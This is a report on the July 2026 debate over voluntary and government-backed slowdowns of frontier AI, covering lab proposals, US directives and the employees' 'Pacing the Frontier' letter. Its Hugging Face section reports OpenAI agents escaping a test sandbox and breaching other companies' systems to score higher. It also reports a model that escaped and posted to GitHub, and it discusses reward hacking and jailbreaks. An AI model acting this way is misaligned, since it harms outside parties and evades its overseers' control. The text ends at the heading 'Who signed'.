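# Voluntary and Government-Backed Slowdowns of AI Development in the July 2026 Debate

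## Why AI companies began to talk about slowing down

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In 2026 the leading American frontier companies were OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. On 28 July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI development may have to be paced. The same day, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI development. More than 1,200 employees had signed it by the next day. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* observed that sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres had led the campaign for a slowdown until then. Company founders and chief scientists were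 now joining it.

Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances, which can mean slowing down without stopping. Pacing is voluntary when a company chooses to slow down, alone or alongside rivals, with no legal duty to do so. It is government-backed when it relies on tools, checks or decisions that governments supply. A government-mandated slowdown is a limit that companies must obey by law, so it is also government-backed. But a government can back a slowdown without requiring it, for instance by checking that companies keep an agreement they made freely. Much of the July debate was about slowdowns of this kind.

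AI companies began to talk about slowing down mainly because of automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. A model that writes code for an engineer automates a little of this work, and one that plans and runs its own experiments automates much more. If each generation of models helps to build a more capable next one, progress may speed up. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, though some reserve the term for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human help.

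Faster progress becomes a concern when combined with misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims or behaving in ways its developers did not intend. A flaw in one model could pass into the models it helps to build, while people have less and less time to notice. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the two problems "go hand in hand" and that handing over control of the process would be insane unless the system is clearly aligned.

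### The race problem

Competition is the usual explanation for why people who are worried about the AI systems they build don't just slow down. A small table shows how this works. Its numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that company.

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

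If company B slows, company A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore gets one point more by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown, which would give each of them 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the name to the AI companies in July 2026.

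A promise to slow down doesn't change the numbers in the table, so each company would still gain a point by breaking its word. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing the better choice. With a penalty of 2, a company whose rival slows gets 2 points for racing and 3 for slowing, and a company whose rival races gets −1 for racing and 0 for slowing. The companies could also do without a penalty if each could quickly see what the other was doing, because a company that slows only while its rival does leaves the rival very little time to collect the 4 points for racing alone. This requires verification, meaning ways for outsiders to check that a company or country is keeping to an agreed limit.

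The payoff of 4 is the most open to dispute, because it assumes that a company gains by racing while its rival slows. If racing were dangerous enough to everyone, including the company that races, that payoff might fall to 2. A company would then do better to slow if its rival slowed (3 against 2), but would still do better to race if its rival raced. Two companies with those payoffs would both slow if each trusted the other to do so, and a credible public promise might be enough to create that trust. People who disagree about whether companies can slow down by themselves are therefore often disagreeing about how dangerous it would be to win the race.

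Real companies face a more complicated version because there are more than two of them, in more than one country, and a great deal of money depends on their continuing. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to "the AI narrative," and that people in Washington and at the companies feared an American slowdown would give China the lead. Chinese developers' open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, were closing the gap. In June, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke of a possible "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

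### The 2023 pause letter

The industry had debated a slowdown once before, in 2023, and the companies opposed it. That March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a think tank called the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to voluntarily pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed. The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time.

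Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added some detail. The pause would not affect most AI research or any product already on the market. It might apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power, since most researchers considered computing power a fair proxy for a model's capability. The institute also suspected that the companies wanted to pause but felt unable to, and it argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure.

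The institute answered the objection that others would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system they may be unable to control. It was in effect disputing the 4 in the table. This had little effect on the companies, perhaps because in 2023 the commercial lead was real while the uncontrollable system was still hypothetical.

Altman answered the letter on 13 April 2023, speaking by video to an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also called it "sort of silly" because an earlier draft claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which he said the company was not doing and would not do for some time. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, he added that OpenAI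 was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out. He agreed that safety standards had to rise as models grew more capable, but he did not think the letter was the best way to achieve that. Gizmodo called his reply "something of a non-answer".

That is a little harsh, because the reply has a point. A pause has to apply to something specific, and "anything more powerful than GPT-4" is a crude description of the danger if some of it comes from new uses of GPT-4 itself. Altman did not dispute the danger. Some weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. The statement also committed its signatories to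 much less, since it named no action.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in June 2026

Three years later, the companies had their own answer to where a pause might be needed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in early May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. On 4 June, Clark and Marina Favaro set out Anthropic's evidence in *When AI builds itself*.

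The most widely repeated figure was that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March survey of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

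Writing code is only part of building a model, so evidence on how well AI does research matters more. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 the company's best model made the code run three times as fast. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open AI safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

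AI models were weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic's researchers selected 129 moments in real projects where a colleague had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to that point, asked for a next step, and had another model judge whether it was better than the human's. Mythos Preview's choice was judged better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. Anthropic also repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and reported in a footnote that the models' choices were judged better in only about a fifth of them. The models' research judgement was improving fast, but good researchers at their best were still well ahead.

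Anthropic described three possible futures. Progress might stall, which it thought unlikely. AI might do most of the work while people kept setting the direction, which was the outcome it thought its evidence pointed to. Or AI might set the direction too, and so improve itself without people. Anthropic did not say that this full recursive self-improvement had arrived or was inevitable. It also acknowledged that speeding up one part of a process moves the bottleneck elsewhere, and its own engineers had already found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some outsiders doubted even these qualified claims.

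Anthropic made its proposal at the end, writing that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or ...", so that society and alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend) could keep up. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. This is the conditional strategy from the race problem, in which a developer slows for as long as the others do and has some means of checking.

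The means for a meaningful pause did not exist. According to Anthropic, such a pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and similar agreements show that rivals can verify limits on dangerous technology, but those arrangements took decades. Any company could stop alone immediately, but this would accomplish much less because it would mostly change who was in front.

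Some coverage left out that last point. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that Anthropic had said "unilaterally tapping the brakes" would likely be good. Anthropic had said this of an effective slowdown, and it warned in the next sentence that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

OpenAI followed on 8 June with *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of company plans. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". They wanted an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce the risk of catastrophe. They said one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", because the incentives of commercial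 and national competition are hard to escape.

The same document lists OpenAI's three main goals, and the first is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. OpenAI was therefore asking for a way to slow AI development while building the technology that made one necessary. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is a difficult research problem that people will not solve in time without help from AI systems. If they are right, slowing automated research also slows some of the safety work, but if they are wrong, their argument justifies the race they say they want to escape. They offered no test for telling which is the case. OpenAI continued to automate its research, and by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort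 for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026).

Both companies, as Gizmodo noted, expected to list their shares on the stock market that year. This gave them a reason to talk up the power of their models and a reason to keep building them, and neither offered to slow down first.

### The rules in force in the United States

AI companies that wanted government help in July 2026 were dealing with a government that had only recently become involved. The Trump administration had favoured light regulation until 7 April, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Officials drafted an executive order in response. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on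 Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that technology leaders, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, had called him. He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not compel companies to submit their models for review, although summaries of it disagree on this point. It gave officials 60 days to write a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they were to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

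The order was also narrow. Its threshold concerned the ability to attack and defend computer systems, and its framework concerned the weeks before release. The order did not limit training or mention automated AI research, which Anthropic and OpenAI would soon name as the thing that might need slowing. The law firm Skadden advised clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that a voluntary scheme could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

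On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On the evening of Friday 12 June, ten days after the signing, companies learned that the government had other powers when it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department used national security export controls, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

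The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards against helping with dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon had found one way to do this to Fable 5. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could already do what the jailbroken Fable had done, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. It wanted government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, but said this directive did not follow such a process.

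Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened next. The company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, just under three weeks after it became unavailable. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Nolan wrote, more strongly, that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout.

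The American system was formally voluntary in July 2026, but the government could cut off users' access to a model overnight. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cited a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If so, the episode was a small trial of voluntary restraint that failed because the company and the government disagreed about the risk. The directive cut off access to two finished models but did not limit the training of new ones, so it was not a slowdown of development.

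### Hassabis's standards body

Company leaders had meanwhile begun to write their own rules. At the G7 summit in June, they proposed sharing oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the heads of government to accept the proposal, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that the standards were enforceable.

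On 14 July Hassabis published a fuller proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It described a field "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", with capabilities advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them. Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

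The body would maintain a regularly updated set of benchmarks, and any model that passed the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. At first, companies would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, because Hassabis wanted to see the tests work before making them mandatory. Passing them would then become a legal condition of selling in the American market. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

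Hassabis gave slowing down one clause, writing that if things became serious enough, the body could go further, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He did not say who would decide when a slowdown was needed, or how the body would know that a company had really slowed. The tests he proposed examine finished models before release. Slowing development would require different mechanisms, because it would have to reach training runs that take place inside the company months earlier and that nobody outside can see. Still, the head of a third leading laboratory had now publicly accepted that someone other than the companies might coordinate the pace of development. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that the other leaders agreed at a high level and that the noises from the administration were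 "very positive". He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

### The Hugging Face breach

The discussion turned from future risks to an actual incident a week later, on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills in what should have been a sealed environment. The agents got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to do better on the test. Nolan reported that two models were involved: the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system that OpenAI had never meant to release. Axios named a second victim, Modal Labs.

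Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the intrusion on their own and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity with its internal testing.

Axios described the break-in as an autonomous effort to score higher, and Nolan wrote that the models were seeking the answers to the test. On either account, they broke through another company's defences to pursue a narrow goal, which is a clear case of misalignment.

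The incident alarmed people at the laboratories partly because OpenAI, one of the best-resourced developers in the world, had lost track of what its systems were doing, and an outsider noticed first. The companies were also handing their research to systems of this kind. A day earlier, OpenAI had described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped another test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Several outside experts thought the later breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had pledged to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm that, but said it had deactivated the research model and cut off its researchers' access to it.

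In a statement to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented incident" and promised a technical report. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, praised the company's help with the investigation. He said in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere should have broad access to AI. That position fits poorly with a slowdown run by a few large developers. In his first public statement, quoted in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), Altman spoke only of "a significant security incident". He later called it the first breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

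## What Altman said about slowing down in July 2026

Altman made his remark about pacing in an hour-long interview on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, released on 28 July. Colossus, the show's publisher, listed the Hugging Face breach and Kimi, a family of Chinese open-weight models, among the interview's subjects. Only a small part of the interview was about slowing down. *Sam Altman*, The AI Corner's newsletter summary of the full conversation, devotes one of its ten points to the breach. Most of the others cover OpenAI's products, its purchases of computing power and Altman's hope that the next twelve months will be the company's best.

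### The training pause and time to harden

Altman began by saying "We paused training" and added that OpenAI had to secure its sandboxes against "multiple zero days being chained together" (Nolan, 2026, *Has OpenAI already quietly hit pause on some AI development?*). A sandbox is a sealed test environment, and a zero-day is a security flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. If a sandbox has several barriers, a flaw in one should not let anything out, but a model can still escape by finding a flaw in each and exploiting them in sequence. According to The AI Corner, OpenAI was rebuilding its sandboxes to catch such chains.

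He then said of the whole field, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," to leave enough time "for society to harden around these new capability levels". Hardening a computer system means removing its weak points before an attacker finds them. A model that can discover unknown flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders have more to do because they have to write a fix, test it and get users to install it. If each new model finds flaws faster than defenders can do that work, the backlog grows. If new models arrived more slowly, defenders would have a chance to clear it.

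Slowing down may also hurt defenders. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki later pointed out that faster development could produce systems able to protect critical infrastructure from AI attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Whether a slowdown helps with hardening therefore depends on whether defenders need time more than they need tools.

Time to harden computer systems is also a narrower reason for slowing down than recursive self-improvement. It concerns what capable models can do to other people's computers, and it would apply even if every model did what its developer intended. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a dangerous skill and used it in a way nobody at OpenAI wanted. Better-defended networks would limit the damage from the next escape but would not stop a model from attempting one.

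It is unclear who Altman means by "we" in his two sentences. Only OpenAI can have "paused training", but no single company sets the rate of AI development. On 27 July, the day before the interview came out, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development* (Park, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had flagged the model for significant cyber capabilities. Changes to OpenAI's own training would not slow Moonshot, so if society needed time to harden, other developers would have to slow down too. Altman said only that this "may" be necessary, and he did not commit OpenAI to going first.

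It is hard to establish how much training OpenAI had paused. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) took Altman to mean that the company had stopped training the model that escaped. That would have been a small sacrifice, because the model was an unreleased research prototype that OpenAI had already deactivated. In Washington that week, Altman called it "permanently deactivated".

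According to TechRepublic, OpenAI later said that after the breach it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model receives a reward for succeeding at a task. Some of this work later resumed under stronger controls, while some remained paused. If Altman was referring to this in July, he had paused work on future products, which is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than retiring a prototype.

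Whether OpenAI paused reinforcement learning or only deactivated the prototype also matters for safety. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, warned that OpenAI's statements about shutting down one model might give false assurance. He was concerned about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. According to Nolan, Calvin argued that reward hacking has much more to do with training methods than with any specific model. If he is right, another model trained the same way might well do the same thing, and pausing reinforcement learning would address the cause better than deactivating the prototype. Outsiders had no way to check what OpenAI had done. Two days after the interview came out, Nolan's headline was still a question about whether the company had paused anything.

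### Where "voluntary" came from

The word "voluntary" seems to have come from a reporter. Ground News' *Sam Altman is ready to decelerate*, which collects coverage from several outlets, reproduces the opening of an article headed "OpenAI CEO: AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare". The article's first sentence reports Altman as saying that developers might need to "voluntarily pump the brakes" on their rapid advances. That wording is the article's paraphrase, apparently of his remark about pacing the rate of AI development, which does not mention brakes or use the word "voluntarily".

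By writing "voluntarily," the reporter added a claim about how a slowdown would happen, when Altman had said only that one might have to happen. The word choice was understandable, because OpenAI had paused without any legal duty to do so, and the American government had no established system for ordering a slowdown.

Park attributes a more specific plan to Altman, in which the industry would regulate itself and the laboratories would create "ostensibly independent organizations" to evaluate the security of models and approaches to safety. "Ostensibly" is surely Park's word. The rest may be accurate, but Park only paraphrases Altman here, while quoting him directly on other matters, and the plan is not among The AI Corner's ten points. This paraphrase is not enough to support Park's conclusion that Altman's approach was "structurally opposed" to the mandatory safety testing that Anthropic's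 Dario Amodei had proposed on 27 July.

Organisations that companies create can still come under government oversight. The standards body that Hassabis had proposed two weeks earlier, for example, would work under federal supervision. Independent evaluation would not slow development by itself, because someone would still have to decide to stop training after an evaluator reported that a model was unsafe.

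### His fear of concentrated power

Altman also called a lot of the talk about AI safety "well-founded", but said that a lot of it came from people who, perhaps without quite realising it, wanted "to concentrate power". In a passage that Park quotes, he said he was "terrified of a world where the very real fears of AI" become a reason to let only a small group have it, on the promise that this group will decide well for everyone else. The AI Corner reports that he would refuse that bargain even for a benefit as large as curing disease. It traces his view to his childhood on the early internet, where nobody supervised him or controlled what he could access.

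Park took the passage as a pointed reference to Amodei's framework. The passage doesn't fit the framework's testing rule very well, since mandatory tests would apply to every developer of a sufficiently capable model, including Anthropic. It fits Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 in June better, although officials had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in a similar way.

How Altman's fear applies to a slowdown depends on whether companies slow training or release. If a company keeps training models but delays releasing them, only its own staff can use increasingly powerful systems, which is close to the outcome he said he feared. If it slows training, nobody gets the next model early. Altman could therefore favour slower training without contradicting himself, but delayed releases are harder to reconcile with his objection.

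Even a slowdown in training needs people to decide when it starts and ends, and they could become a small, powerful group. The blogger thezvi, who supported preparing for a slowdown, conceded in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that steering AI necessarily gives some group a collective means of doing so. He wrote that there are reasons to worry about this, so people should work out the best way to arrange it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had a worry much like Altman's but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and Semafor counted him among the leaders who disagreed with the call to slow down.

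Both men also had a commercial reason to want AI widely available. OpenAI sells access to its models, and in the interview Altman described refocusing the company on making intelligence abundant and cheap. This doesn't make the fear insincere, and Altman returned to it the following month in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), which covered the interview on 23 August, quotes him saying people should "deeply control the future". TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* quotes him on those who are "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they feel they must protect the world.

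In The AI Corner's paraphrase of the July interview, the harder problem is pacing an entire industry without it looking like regulatory capture or quiet collusion. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it and bends them to its own advantage. Large laboratories that ask the government for limits invite this suspicion because the limits may also hold back smaller competitors. If laboratories instead agree on limits among themselves, they may be suspected of collusion, since rivals who agree to produce less may simply be protecting their profits. If the paraphrase is fair, the problem raised in the interview applies to both government limits and voluntary agreements, and it is not evidence that Altman thought voluntary agreements were less open to suspicion.

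### What he told reporters in Washington

Altman spent that week in Washington, previewing OpenAI's next family of models to senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On Wednesday 29 July he told reporters on Capitol Hill, "We've talked about the need to pace it as the models get more capable". He thought this was "in everyone's interest". Axios reported that he had discussed this with White House officials, and paraphrased his "need to pace" as a need to slow development. "Need" is firmer than the "may have to" from the podcast, but he was still talking about future, more capable models, and he named no date or threshold.

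He also told reporters that he agreed with many of the principles in the employees' letter and that OpenAI researchers had helped draft it. OpenAI's official account had already posted a message supporting the letter on the day the interview came out, and so had Anthropic's, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*. Anthropic said that its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for tools to pace frontier development deliberately, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development*.

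The letter was a request to the US government, and Altman's company endorsed it on the same day he talked about pacing on the podcast. It is therefore difficult to contrast his "voluntary" slowdown with the employees' government-backed one.

Altman does not appear to have signed the letter. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) named Amodei, Meta executives and OpenAI researchers among the signatories, but described Altman only as a supporter of pacing. Agreeing with "many of the principles" also leaves him room to disagree with the rest, which signing would not.

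The letter asked for the means to slow down later and did not call for an immediate pause, so supporting it was not necessarily inconsistent with showing officials the next models. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Altman may have meant something similar. In August he still intended to push for an early release of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, according to thezvi. A company can support that kind of slowdown and still release models as quickly as before, at least for a while, so it is hard to tell from its behaviour whether its support is serious.

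### Company action now, government tools later

The evidence that Altman favoured voluntary action is OpenAI's training pause, an adverb one reporter used, and Park's paraphrase. Only the pause comes from Altman's own account, and a company's response to its own security failure is weak evidence of how its chief executive wants a whole industry to slow down. OpenAI also may not have chosen the pause entirely freely, because the breach may have crossed the "critical" threshold at which the company had pledged to stop.

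There is better evidence that he wanted governments involved. In June he and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. In July he discussed pacing with the White House, and his company backed a letter to the government. In an earlier interview, he defended OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon and said he believed strongly that governments should be more powerful than AI companies, as Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman's Revealing New Interview* reports. His objection to a small group deciding for everyone also suggests he wanted governments involved, since it applies to a few company leaders at least as much as to an elected government. But in none of these remarks did he call for a government-mandated slowdown.

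Altman's words and OpenAI's conduct best fit the view that companies should act now and governments should use their own tools later. OpenAI could pause its own training immediately, but it could not set the pace for Anthropic, Google or Moonshot, and the means of doing so did not yet exist. This reading is an inference from a podcast and some answers to reporters, and it makes his position look more like a plan than it was. If models became too dangerous before governments had built their tools, the companies would have to either slow down together without them or continue, and it is unclear from Altman's July remarks which he would choose.

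In September, Pachocki argued that leading laboratories should pace themselves voluntarily and that such slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). A week later, Altman again voiced support for pacing and accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). By 30 November he was asking for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", which could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Such limits would cap capability rather than speed, though a cap that rose slowly enough would also slow development.

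## What the employees' letter asked of the US government

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that OpenAI endorsed on the day of Altman's podcast, is fewer than 160 words long. It contains six sentences of reasons and one request, and much of the argument about it has been over how much it commits anyone to.

### The reasons and the request

The signatories begin by saying that AI could make the future much better but that nothing guarantees this. They say they are writing now because the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They admit it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Anthropic made the same argument in June. The letter doesn't mention the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI had disclosed it only a week earlier.

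Signatories could add personal comments, and a few gave impressions, rather than measurements, of how much of their own work AI had taken over. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the comments and the list of names on launch day in a file also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote that the models did more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and was not sure "if or where it tops out". Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, was still writing code a year earlier but now gives Claude high-level instructions and lets it run the experiments.

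In the next sentence, the most heavily hedged, the signatories write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They don't say that anyone needs more time today. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" in her comment and thought that the world might never need it. But she said that nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis, so the work had to start earlier.

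The signatories then say that the companies can't provide this option themselves because each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They see the same prisoner's dilemma between countries, so an agreement among American companies would not be enough. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought coordinating the American laboratories was feasible and perhaps even straightforward. He was much more worried about an arms race with China, and compared it to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere but went ahead with it.

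According to the letter, the world also lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier. The letter does not define these tools, but presumably the technical ones would include ways to measure how fast AI is advancing and to verify that a developer is following a limit, and the governance ones would include the agreements and institutions that set the limit.

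Finally, the signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop these tools. They say this would build on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. That probably refers to the voluntary testing framework in the 2 June executive order. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the mention of existing work was meant to win over the White House by presenting the request as a continuation of its own policy.

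It would go well beyond that policy, because automated AI research happens inside companies, using models that the public may never see. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the letter, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, which might "slow access without slowing the frontier".

### What the signatories did not ask for

The signatories asked for government-backed pacing only in the sense that government would help build the tools for it. Companies could later use those tools to keep a voluntary agreement, or governments could use them to enforce a mandatory one. The letter does not propose a law or ask any company to slow down now. It also doesn't say how capable AI would have to become, or how fast it would have to advance, before anyone should act, and it names no agency or deadline for the work.

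Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". The AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to keeping the brakes working and not strapping a rocket engine to the back, at least until the driver can turn the rocket off.

Many headlines presented the employees' request to prepare for a slowdown as a request for one. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by the local television station ABC11, began by saying that top staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI development. Notebookcheck's article had a similar headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, but its first sentence correctly described tools for slowing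 AI "if necessary".

Other outlets made a different mistake by presenting the letter as a call for regulation. Engadget's headline was *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026), and CBS News reported that the signatories wanted tighter regulation of the industry. The letter mentions strengthening oversight as something that extra time would allow, but it doesn't request any rules for companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* more accurately reported that the statement called for neither a stop nor a pause.

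The headlines do describe what some signatories wanted. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation "now, before it's too late" and thought the risks too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. But these were personal comments, and signing the letter did not imply agreement with them.

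### Who signed

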